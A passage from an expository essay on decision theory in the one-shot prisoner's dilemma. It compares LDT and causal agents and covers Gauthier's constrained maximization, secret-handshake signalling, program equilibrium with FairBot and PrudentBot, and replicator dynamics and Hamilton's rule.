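The LDT agent counts what its copies give it, while the caring agent counts what it gives them, and these amounts are equal if all members of a type behave alike. The two agents also face the same threshold when the link or the concern is weaker. An LDT agent with only a probability *c* of being tied to its type cooperates when *c* × *x* is above 1/5, and a causal agent that values other members' payoffs at a fraction *w* of its own cooperates when *w* × *x* is above 1/5. At *x* = 0.99, the causal agent cooperates if it values another member's point at a little over a fifth of its own.

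The match also doesn't depend on these particular payoffs, if the agents can randomize. Suppose a defector gets 8 from a cooperator instead of 6, and *x* is 1/4. Selfish LDT agents do best by each cooperating with probability 3/4, which gives them an average of about 1.28, compared with 1.25 if they always cooperated. Now suppose that causal agents who value their type's total follow the same strategy. An agent raises that total by 3 on average when it cooperates with another member of its type, and lowers it by 1 when it cooperates with an outsider. Since outsiders are three times as common, these effects cancel, and the agent has no reason to change its strategy. Emmons and colleagues also prove an extension of their theorem to several teams, which explains this result. Agents that value their type's total form a team, and the team's best common strategy is best for each of its members.

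Dai objected that the two groups are not interchangeable, because a lone TDT agent facing two causal agents gains no advantage. The participant answered that the comparison should be between two groups that can both coordinate internally, each caring only about itself, and that the larger group will then cooperate while the smaller defects. With the payoffs used here, that happens only if the smaller group makes up less than a fifth of the population. A group of 40% would gain 2 points from its own members' cooperation and lose 1 by cooperating, so it would cooperate as well, and everybody would average 5.

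So size matters, but causal agents do not form a group of this kind at any size. They always defect, and whenever two of them meet, each gets 1. They would cooperate only if either their values or their reasoning changed, and a difference in either could explain the cooperators' choices in the running example. The example's description says that every agent values only its own payoff, but an observer who saw only the agents' choices could not confirm that.

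### An attack that nobody can return

Dai thought it was wrong to describe TDT agents as caring about each other, since one would exploit another if it could do so without any loss to itself. For example, one TDT agent might be able to attack and take over another in a single encounter. The victim would make no decision that the attacker's choice could be correlated with.

Suppose the attacker gains 1 and the victim loses 5. An agent that values its type's total will not attack, because the type would lose 4 overall. A selfish TDT agent that knows it is the attacker will attack, because it gains 1 and loses nothing. The two kinds of agent therefore act differently here, even though they act the same way in the prisoner's dilemma.

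Dai allowed that the selfish agent might hold back for another reason. Its decision could be correlated with the decisions of other AIs that are in a position to attack *it*, perhaps in other situations or universes. An updateless agent would take this into account even after learning that it was the attacker. If it started out with an even chance of being attacker or victim, a policy of attacking would be worth

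½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2

It would therefore refrain. But if it had begun with a probability *a* of being the attacker, attacking would have an expected value of *a* − 5(1 − *a*), which is positive when *a* is above 5/6. An agent that was built to be strong, and knew this from the start, could attack the weak without inconsistency. The caring agent would refrain whatever its initial probability of being the attacker. Dai also pointed out that even when the selfish agent refrains, its reasoning is very different from concern for the victim.

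### Committing before knowing one's own goals

The participant replied that concern for other TDT agents ought to follow from the right decision theory, and described an agent that has just woken up. It has observed nothing about the world, and its own utility function is in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope at once, or first commit to cooperating with every agent that ever wakes in the same position. Cooperation on that scale would probably increase total utility, and so each agent's expected utility, so the agent should commit before looking. The commitment would later stop it from stealing five dollars from a sleeping agent who would lose more than the thief gained.

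A selfish causal agent would not accept the offer. It would expect its commitment to bind only itself, so its future self would give up a point in each prisoner's dilemma without changing what the other agents did. The commitment is worthwhile only to an agent that already thinks of the others' commitments as tied to its own. The story therefore derives something like concern from LDT's way of reasoning, and cannot replace that reasoning as the explanation of why LDT agents cooperate. It also does not resolve Dai's puzzle, since agents with the supposedly better theory still get lower payoffs. The participant had seen the problem, and admitted having trouble saying formally how caring about one another differs from being smart enough to cooperate.

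The agent in the story must also compare the goals that might be in the envelope. If it could turn out to want paperclips or staples, it needs to know how many paperclips are worth one staple, and neither goal determines this. Oesterheld argues that agents cooperating in this way gain the most if they all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Choosing the weights is a further problem, absent from the running example only because the agents' positions are symmetric and every point counts the same.

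Another question is why an agent that has already seen its goals should act as if it had not. Most agents never have a moment when they can reason but do not yet want anything. *You're Not One "You"* illustrates the difficulty with a coin toss. Bob will receive $2 on heads if and only if a predictor expects Clare to pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, so she wants Clare to be the sort of person who pays. Clare cares only about herself, so once the coin has landed tails she has no reason to pay. The essay suggests that one person before the toss, after heads and after tails may be related in the same way as Alice, Bob and Clare. If so, telling the person who sees tails that paying has the higher expected value would be circular, because it has that value only for the person before the toss.

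The agent that commits before opening its envelope is in Alice's position, and the attacker that knows its own strength is in Clare's. Arguing that the attacker ought to identify with its ignorant predecessor assumes the point in dispute.

### Armstrong's theory of identical copies

Armstrong argues that a decision problem involving copies has no answer until we specify how much the copies care about each other. In one of his cases, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Nobody who wakes knows how the coin landed. The case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which one person wakes either once or twice, with an amnesia drug in between. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who wakes should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong sets that dispute aside and asks what each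 person should do.

Suppose everyone who wakes can buy, for *t* dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The copies reason identically, so all buy or none do.

| What the copies value | Expected gain if all buy | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | ½ × (−*t*) + ½ × 2(1 − *t*) | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | ½ × (−*t*) + ½ × (1 − *t*) | 1/2 |

At a price of 60 cents, copies that value total welfare buy the ticket and copies that value average welfare refuse it, even though they agree about the coin and how their choices are linked. Copies that care about a single cause, and not about anyone's welfare, would buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar if their winnings went to that cause.

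Again, we can't tell from an agent's behavior how it reasons. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 will generally make the same decisions as a causal agent that gives it 1/3. If they care about total welfare, both would pay up to 2/3 here. An evidential agent that gave heads 1/3 would pay up to 4/5, because it would count the second copy twice, as the driver did when he chose to exit too often.

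Two of the theory's principles matter most here. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, and the second is that the history behind a problem is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Armstrong uses both to extend an answer from the Sleeping Beauty case, where someone exists beforehand and could make a commitment, to the machine's creations, who had no earlier selves. He concludes that the creations should act as someone who existed beforehand would have wanted.

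This resembles the argument from the sealed envelope, but Armstrong limits the first principle, because an agent cannot count on committing a future self who will have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. Copies that value total welfare agree about which outcomes are better, so the limit about different preferences does not affect them. Selfish copies disagree about which outcomes are better, so consistency alone is not enough in their case.

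Armstrong argues that the decisions of agents who are not identical become linked if all of them believe they are linked and act on that belief. He describes the result as a version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems about copies, and claims only that following it allows certain gains. In the running example, the causal agents do not link their decisions in this way, so the gains would go to agents that do, and to the causal agents who meet them.

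### What an updateless agent can mean by "me"

Armstrong distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness and says they lead to different decisions. How much a selfish copy values the ticket can depend on what it means by "me". Suppose it means whoever has woken. After heads it is the only copy, and after tails it is equally likely to be either. It then expects to gain ½ × (−*t*) + ½ × (1 − *t*) from the ticket, so it will pay up to 1/2, like a copy that values average welfare.

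Now suppose instead that the copy thinks of itself as the occupant of a particular room, without knowing which, and that the machine fills the second room only on tails. The first room's occupant exists either way, so its average gain is ½ − *t*. The second room's occupant exists only after tails, so its average gain is ½ × (1 − *t*). The copy cares only about itself on this reading, as on the previous one, but if it gives the two rooms equal weight, it will pay up to 2/3, like a copy that values total welfare.

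The difficulty is greatest for an updateless agent, because it sets its observations aside, and "the payoff of the agent seeing this" then doesn't refer to any particular agent. Dai included the problem in his 2023 list. He wrote that UDT avoids it by assuming that agents have no values that refer to themselves in this way, whereas people apparently do. Kosoy answered that it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is a failure of rationality, much like being unable to stick to one's plans from day to day. Her answer helps an agent that can commit before it is copied, but is less help to one that is already among copies and wants the best for itself.

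One solution is for a selfish updateless agent to maximize the average payoff of all the agents it might turn out to be. Its decision then depends on which agents those are. Armstrong finds a similar connection in the Sleeping Beauty problem between the people an agent cares about and the group of observers it reasons as if it were drawn from.

Suppose that LDT agents make up a tenth of the population in the running example. If an updateless agent averages only over LDT agents, it gets 0.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. If it also counts the causal agents it might have been, the average is 1.4 when the LDT agents cooperate and 1 when they defect, so it cooperates. It would call itself selfish in both cases, but it would follow the type-level standard in the first case and the whole-population standard in the second.

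## What changes when agents can recognise each other's type

The causal agents lead by one point in the running example because nobody can tell them apart from LDT agents. Suppose instead that every agent can see its partner's type before choosing. An LDT agent then cooperates with its own type and defects against causal agents, since cooperating with a known defector would earn it nothing. In the 99-to-1 population the averages become:

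- for an LDT agent, 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96
- for a causal agent, 1

The LDT agents' average rises by only 0.01, while each causal agent loses 4.95. The population average falls from 4.96 to 4.92, because each time an LDT agent refuses to cooperate, it saves one point and its partner misses out on five. If the causal agents will defect anyway, whole-population optimality favours cooperating with them even when everyone can see their type.

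LDT agents also no longer need to make up a fifth of the population to do better by cooperating than by defecting. Their average payoff is 1 + 4*x*, which is above 1 however rare they are. A causal agent that could change its type before meeting anyone would choose to, because LDT agents would see the change and cooperate with it, raising its average payoff from 1 to 4.96. Dai's complaint that a causal agent has no reason to adopt UDT therefore does not apply when types are visible.

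### Gauthier's two kinds of maximizer

Real agents can seldom identify each other's type so easily. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called agents "translucent" if their dispositions are only partly visible. His *constrained maximizer* cooperates with partners it believes are constrained maximizers too, and defects against everyone else. His *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the best reply for itself to what others do, so it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, as a causal agent does.

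Let *m* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and let *e* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it. In all other cases both players defect. With the payoffs used here, the averages against each kind of partner are:

| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
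| **Constrained maximizer** | 1 + 4*m* | 1 − *e* |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 1 + 5*e* | 1 |

If constrained maximizers have share *x*, they average 1 + 4*mx* − *e*(1 − *x*), and straightforward maximizers average 1 + 5*ex*. The constrained maximizers earn more when 4*mx* is greater than *e*(4*x* + 1), which is to say when

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/(4*x*)

Gauthier's own formula covers any prisoner's dilemma. He sets the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0, and writes *u″* for mutual cooperation and *u′* for mutual defection. In the letters used here, his condition is

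*m*/*e* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *x*)*u′*/[*x*(*u″* − *u′*)]

If we divide the running payoffs by 6, *u″* becomes 5/6 and *u′* becomes 1/6. The first term is then 5/4 and the second is (1 − *x*)/(4*x*). Their sum is still 1 + 1/(4*x*).

Suppose *m* is 0.9, *e* is 0.3 and the population is evenly split. The ratio *m*/*e* is 3, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so the constrained maximizers should do better. They average 1 + 1.8 − 0.15 = 2.65, and the straightforward maximizers average 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. If the four payoffs were instead evenly spaced, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the threshold for the same evenly split population would be 3, and the two types would tie with the same *m* and *e*.

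For agents that cooperate with everybody, *m* and *e* are both 1. Their ratio is 1, which is below the threshold at every *x*, so the formula also reproduces the defectors' lead under anonymity.

### When a signal is worth acting on

The two probabilities are not independent, because an agent that trusts people more readily will recognize more cooperators and also fall for more defectors. Suppose each agent receives a separate signal of its partner's type that is right with probability *a*, and constrained maximizers cooperate whenever the signal indicates one of their own. Then *e* is 1 − *a*. Two constrained maximizers both read each other correctly with probability *a*², but sometimes only one of them does, and it cooperates while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds such accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. With the running payoffs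 it actually helps the constrained maximizers on average, because one player's 6 and the other's 0 add up to more than two payoffs of 1. They average 1 + 4*a* against each other, and come out ahead overall when

*a*/(1 − *a*) > 1 + 1/(4*x*)

When *x* is 0.99, a signal that is right 56% of the time is enough for LDT agents to outscore causal agents, but in the running example acting on it would lower the LDT agents' own average. With a signal that is right 90% of the time, like the one Topper's agents receive, LDT agents that act on it average 4.56 and causal agents 1.50. LDT agents that ignore it and cooperate with everyone average 4.95. They do better because causal agents are so rare that eleven of every twelve partners the signal marks as causal are really LDT agents. The signal would have to be right about 99.75% of the time before acting on it raised the LDT agents' average.

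Under type-level optimality, LDT agents should therefore ignore a fairly good signal and let the causal agents outscore them. But in an evenly split population, the same 90% signal is worth using because it raises the LDT average from 2.5 to 2.75.

### Choosing a disposition and acting on it

Gauthier wanted to show that cooperating can be rational. His argument goes:

1. A rational disposition is one that maximizes the agent's expected utility, given the dispositions of others.
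2. Where agents are translucent enough and enough of them are constrained maximizers, constrained maximization is that disposition.
3. It is rational to act on a rational disposition.
4. So in those conditions it is rational for constrained maximizers to cooperate with each other.

The first step of Gauthier's argument about dispositions makes it a per-agent argument. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, quotes him as "taking others' dispositions as fixed" while the individual works out which disposition is best for him. Others can partly see the individual's disposition, so it still affects how they treat him. This is why the per-agent standard can favor cooperation here when it could not under anonymity.

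Most critics attack the third step. Suppose a constrained maximizer's partner has recognized it and is about to cooperate. Defecting would now yield 6 instead of 5, and the agent has already secured the benefit of looking trustworthy. Similarly, a disposition to retaliate whatever the consequences may deter an attacker, but it doesn't follow that retaliating is rational once deterrence has failed. Critics argue that if the constrained maximizer can't override its disposition, its cooperation is no longer a rational choice, and if it can, a rational agent would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a similar question about why either player should expect the other to carry out a visible intention when ignoring it would yield more.

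Gauthier could answer that an agent prepared to defect at the last moment was never a constrained maximizer, and that its partner would probably have noticed. That is true, but it shows only that being unable to defect is useful. Sugden reports a subtler defense, in which nobody first picks a disposition and then has to act on it. The choice among dispositions is just "a heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximize utility. Causal theorists will still say that a utility-maximizing disposition can require acts that don't maximize utility, and that rationality concerns the acts.

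The objection is weaker when someone designs the agents. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter Danielson treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that makes a player the kind of player it is, not as an intention the player forms during the game. A designer can choose the algorithm for its results, and the agent does not reconsider it later.

LDT agents do not need the third step, because they evaluate the output of their decision procedure and treat the partner's reading of that procedure as depending on that output. An updateless agent would cooperate even after learning that its partner was already committed, for the same reason that it leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to leave the money will also think it is irrational to cooperate here.

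Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a kind of translucency that avoids the dispute. In their model, a player believes that if he switches strategy, the other player may detect the switch itself. Suppose a partner who was going to cooperate will notice a decision to defect with probability *α*, and will then defect as well. Defecting is worth 6(1 − *α*) + *α* = 6 − 5*α* and cooperating is worth 5, so an agent should cooperate when *α* is above 1/5. A causal agent can accept this reasoning because its choice affects what its partner does. But the model applies only if the partner can still react after the choice, which the rules of the running example exclude.

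Franssen raises a different objection, arguing that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational actors who are all choosing their dispositions. With *m* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.3, constrained maximizers do better only when their share is above 1/8. A newcomer should therefore become a constrained maximizer if most of the others already are, and a straightforward one if hardly any are. If everyone chooses at once, each needs to know what the rest will choose, and in a population of straightforward maximizers, no one has a reason to change.

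### Blushes and the cost of looking

Defectors gain by passing for cooperators, and when they succeed, *e* rises in Gauthier's model. In the evenly split population with *m* at 0.9, the constrained maximizers lose their entire lead once defectors fool them 60% of the time. The model takes *m* and *e* as given, so it assumes without explanation that defectors cannot improve their disguise.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considers blushing as a signal that is hard to fake. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a known blusher can gain a great deal where trust matters. The signal works only if the blush is involuntary, since a liar who could suppress it would get the advantages of being trusted without the embarrassment. Frank builds a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them commit to acts that will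 later look unattractive.

Tastes of this kind also avoid the objection to acting on a disposition. If guilt reduced the value of exploiting a cooperator from 6 to 4, an agent with a conscience would prefer to cooperate with a trustworthy partner. But the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, just as it ceases to be one when agents value their partners' payoffs.

A blush is no use unless somebody looks for it, and looking takes effort. Suppose an LDT agent can pay *k* points to learn its partner's type for certain. If all LDT agents pay, they average 1 + 4*x* − *k*. If none do and they cooperate with everyone, they average 5*x*. Paying is worthwhile only when

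1 − *x* > *k*

so the share of causal agents has to exceed the price. In the 99-to-1 population, LDT agents would refuse to pay even 0.02 points for perfect information, because it would bring them 4.94 instead of 4.95. The causal agents would then keep their 5.95. If the causal agents made up 10% of the population, the same information would be cheap, and LDT agents that bought it would average 4.58 while the causal agents got 1. Costly recognition thus protects cooperators against numerous defectors and leaves a small minority of them alone.

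### The secret handshake

The cases so far have included some cooperators, but the biologist's version of the problem starts with a population in which everybody defects. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson introduced mutants that carry a signal and look for it in their opponents. The signal itself has no effect on payoffs. Mutants play the established strategy against opponents without the signal, and a more rewarding one against each other. Robson applied the idea to games with several stable strategies with different payoffs, and showed how such a mutant could destroy the less rewarding ones.

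Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, apply the secret handshake to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Their mutants cooperate with others that give the handshake and defect against everyone else. If a share *s* of the population gives the handshake, its members average 1 + 4*s* with the payoffs used here, while ordinary defectors average 1, so the mutants do better however few they are. They don't need a theory of why copies should cooperate, or even the ability to reason.

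Their weakness is that a mutant could give the handshake and then defect, and once such fakers appear, the handshake no longer identifies cooperators. A faker would earn one point more than an honest mutant in every game with a partner that gave the handshake, the same lead that causal agents have in the running example.

Wiseman and Yilankaya let the signal reduce its sender's payoff. If the reduction is *k* points, honest mutants do better than ordinary defectors only when *s* is above *k*/4, which makes it harder for them to get started. But the fakers lose *k* points too. Once they have driven out the honest mutants, they average 1 − *k* while ordinary defectors, who don't signal, average 1, so the fakers die out. A new group of honest mutants can then try again. This fits Wiseman and Yilankaya's finding that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become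 extremely rare. A signal that can be faked may thus support cooperation in episodes rather than permanently.

The outcome can also depend on which mutations are likely. *Efficiency and stochastic stability in normal form games* (Man, 2012) follows Robson's approach but assumes that a mutation changing both an agent's signal and its behavior is far rarer than one changing only one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this assumption seems to favor fakers, because the first honest mutant needs both a new signal and a new response to it, while a faker descended from that mutant only has to stop cooperating.

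### Programs that read each other

A program's source code is a much better guide to its behavior than a blush is to a person's. The TDT agents in Dai's three-player game could also read code, but they didn't know which of the other players they were facing, so they couldn't defect against only the causal agent. Suppose two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code as input.

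The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so it meets the per-agent standard, but the moves the programs make need not be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 5 each, and a player who replaces one with anything else gets at most 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code would make the programs defect against each other.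 This is an extreme form of the trouble LDT agents have with near-copies.

A program could ignore the wording of its opponent's code and simulate what the opponent would do. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. The encyclopedia describes a related problem with two players who each decide to imitate the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy their strategies, and nothing in the strategies determines which will happen.

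Programs that simulate each other can avoid an infinite regress if each one cooperates outright with a small probability ε and simulates its opponent only when it does not. Eventually some simulation in the chain cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. Two such programs therefore cooperate with each other, but the chain has an average length of about 1/ε, and a program that always defects exploits them with probability ε.

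### Cooperation on proof of cooperation

Barasz and colleagues avoid simulation with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, nobody can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

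It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and one might expect both to wait for the other and defect. Vladimir Slepnev found that they cooperate. The proof depends on a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which concerns statements of the form "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true". If a formal system of the required strength can prove such a statement about *P*, then it can prove *P* itself. The argument then runs:

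1. Let *P* be the claim that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If there is a proof of *P*, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 by examining FairBot's code. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove *P*.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

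FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, so this reasoning does not equally support mutual defection. Two FairBots can cooperate without identical code, even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different formal systems. Each recognizes the other by what it will do, so FairBot could also deal with the agent that King's commenter imagined, a copy with one added instruction to defect against the original. FairBot would find no proof that this agent cooperates, so it would defect.

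*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives that two FairBots form a program equilibrium, again assuming the formal system is sound. With the running payoffs, a player facing FairBot can get 5 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and at most 1 by submitting one that defects. Even a causal agent would therefore submit FairBot if it expected to face one, because the code it submits affects what its opponent does. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since a player would gain nothing by switching to FairBot. The per-agent standard therefore permits cooperation without requiring it, as with Gauthier's dispositions.

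Barasz and colleagues were not satisfied with FairBot, because it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates no matter what, and so gets 5 where it could get 6. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, and remark that nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return. Their PrudentBot makes an extra check. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and will also defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this check. The payoffs of the program in each row are:

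| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **PrudentBot** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the extra check. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it must prove that FairBot cannot find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that FairBot's system is consistent, which the system cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot must also check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that among programs of this general kind, one that checks only how its opponent will treat it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so it cannot tell them apart.

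These results require a more reliable signal than a blush. Each program must receive the code that its opponent will actually run, since a player who could show FairBot's code and run DefectBot would collect 6. The results also require a great deal of computing power. The basic argument sets no limit on proof length, but a practical FairBot would need one. Barasz and colleagues say that a version which checks all proofs up to some length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough, though the computation might be intractably long. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

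## Which type of agent spreads when success is copied

So far, the mix of types has stayed fixed. But payoffs can change how common a type is, because people imitate those who do well and animals that do well leave more offspring. Suppose the agents in the running example play once per generation and then die, each leaving one offspring of its own type for every point it scored. As in the original example, no agent can recognize its partner's type.

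### The decline of the cooperators

Biologists and economists describe such a process with *replicator dynamics*. A type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Its share therefore grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less.

Consider first a type that always cooperates, whatever its share. Its members average 5*x*, defectors average 1 + 5*x*, and the population averages 1 + 4*x*. The cooperators' next share is therefore

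*x* × 5*x*/(1 + 4*x*)

Because 5*x* is less than 1 + 4*x* whenever there are any defectors, the cooperators' share falls at every mix. The population's average payoff falls with it, from almost 5 toward 1. If agents reproduce continuously instead of in generations, *x* changes at the rate *x*(5*x* − 1 − 4*x*), or −*x*(1 − *x*).

LDT agents that know their share decline in the same way at first, but they stop cooperating once *x* drops below 1/5. Starting from the 99-to-1 population, the figures are:

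| Generation | Share of LDT agents | LDT average | Causal average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.95 | 5.95 | 4.96 |
| 10 | 94% | 4.69 | 5.69 | 4.75 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.21 | 4.21 | 3.57 |
| 25 | 24% | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| 26 | 14% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From generation 26 on, every agent defects and leaves one offspring, so the shares stop changing. The share of agents that cooperated regardless would keep falling, to 6.5%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the next three generations. The LDT agents survive because they stop cooperating, though by then the causal agents outnumber them six to one.

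A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when nearly everyone uses it, a small group using any other strategy earns less than the majority and so dies out. Cooperation fails this test because a rare defector gets 6 among cooperators who get 5. Defection passes because a rare cooperator gets almost nothing among defectors who get 1. Both results hold even though everyone would get 5 if all cooperated.

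Defection is stable here, but CDT itself is not, because a few LDT agents in a population of CDT agents also defect and earn the same 1, so selection does not remove them. Their share of the population can then drift by chance, but if it rises above a fifth, they start cooperating and selection reduces it again. In a large population, chance is therefore much more likely to eliminate the LDT agents than the CDT agents.

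### Would far-sighted LDT agents defect sooner?

If the LDT agents had all defected from the beginning, they would have kept their 99% share forever. Whether they should have depends on what they value. Agents that value only their own points have no reason to care what share their type has after they die.

Suppose instead that the LDT agents want as many descendants as possible, however distant. If they always defect, each leaves one offspring per generation, and its line never grows. If they cooperate until their share falls below 1/5, each of the original LDT agents has on average more than a quadrillion descendants by generation 26. LDT agents are then a small minority, but the population is vastly larger. Defecting for a few generations before then would not help them, because it would leave the shares unchanged and only delay the growth.

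That calculation assumes unlimited room. If the environment can support only a fixed number of agents, an agent that earns the population's average leaves one surviving offspring. A cooperating LDT agent in the 99-to-1 population would leave 4.95/4.96, slightly less than one, but if all the LDT agents defected, each would leave one. LDT agents that wanted surviving offspring would therefore defect even if they looked only one generation ahead. Measured in surviving offspring, their game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent leaves one whether all cooperate or all defect.

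### Three players and their children

LDT agents who could recognize causal agents could also protect their share by no longer helping them. *Decision Theory Paradox*, a LessWrong post from August 2011, examines this choice in a game where Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random, wipes their memories and shows each the others' source code. Defecting gives an agent 2 children of its own type. Cooperating gives it none, but gives each of the other two agents 3. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.

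A TDT agent cooperates whenever at least one of the others follows TDT, because two TDT agents who both cooperate get 3 children each from the exchange, and would get 2 if they both defected. But this allows a DefectBot, which always defects, to join two TDT agents and collect 8 children, more than the 6 that each of three TDT agents would get together. If the TDT agents have share *x*, the average numbers of children are

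- for a TDT agent, 2 + 2*x* + 2*x*²
- for a DefectBot, 2 + 6*x*²

Both types average the same number of children when *x*, the share of TDT agents, is 1/2, and the population settles there. Below 1/2, the share of TDT agents grows, because a TDT agent gains from meeting even one other TDT agent, while a DefectBot gains only if it meets two. In the settled population, both types average 3.5 children, compared with 6 among TDT agents alone. If defecting instead brings 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents by a hundred to one.

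TDT agents do even worse against CliqueBots, which in this game cooperate only if both other agents are CliqueBots. According to the post, CliqueBots take over from any starting mix that includes DefectBots and TDT agents. The post asks why TDT loses a contest that looks fair.

Several commenters answered that TDT had not lost. The TDT agents were trying to maximize their number of children, and they did. Their goal did not include grandchildren or their share of the population. One commenter argued that judging them by their share treated the game as zero-sum, which a prisoner's dilemma is not. Another pointed out that if the TDT agents all became CliqueBots, they would drive out the DefectBots and have many more descendants in the long run.

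The puzzle relies on the agents' indifference to later generations, as its author explained six days later in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. TDT agents who care about distant descendants cooperate only when both other agents follow TDT. With this policy they average 2 + 4*x*² children, while DefectBots average 2, so the TDT agents crowd out the DefectBots.

Refusing to help DefectBots takes several generations to benefit a TDT agent's line. Starting from equal numbers, a TDT agent that refuses has 3 children on average instead of 3.5. After three generations its line is still slightly behind, with about 42 members instead of 43, but after four it has 203 instead of 150. The author notes that the policy may not be worthwhile if the agents discount the future heavily or expect Omega to end the game soon.

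Unlike CliqueBots, TDT agents that care about the future can still cooperate with anyone who doesn't threaten their growth. When two TDT agents meet an agent that always cooperates, all three can cooperate and get 6 children each. Two CliqueBots that meet the same agent defect and get 5 each. But these policies all depend on knowing who the other players are. In the anonymous population, an LDT agent can't refuse to help causal agents without also defecting against its own type.

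### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Cooperators can also spread without recognizing anyone, if circumstances bring them together more often than random matching would. *Assortment* measures how much more often. Let *s* be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, minus the chance that a defector's partner does. Under random matching *s* is 0, and if everyone meets only their own type, *s* is 1. In between, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*x*, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *s*)*x*. The averages become:

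- for a cooperator, 5*s* + 5(1 − *s*)*x*
- for a defector, 1 + 5(1 − *s*)*x*

The cooperators' lead is 5*s* − 1, so they spread when

*s* > 1/5

This is a case of *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton used to explain how animals could evolve to help their relatives. Helping can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, is greater than the helper's loss. Here a cooperator gives up 1 and its partner gains 5. When cooperation is a rare trait that siblings share half the time, *s* is 1/2, so siblings would evolve to cooperate. First cousins would not, since their relatedness is only 1/8.

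Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives the rule in this form and quotes Hamilton's remark that kinship is just one source of the correlation. Altruists may also recognize each other, or a gene for altruism may happen to make its carriers prefer the same habitat.

The threshold does not depend on *x* because cooperation adds the same 5 points to a partner's payoff whatever the partner does. If a defector got 8 from a cooperator instead of 6, the cooperators' lead would be 5*s* − 1 − 2(1 − *s*)*x*, which shrinks as cooperators become more common. With *s* at 0.3, cooperation would spread from a few mutants until cooperators made up about 36% of the population.

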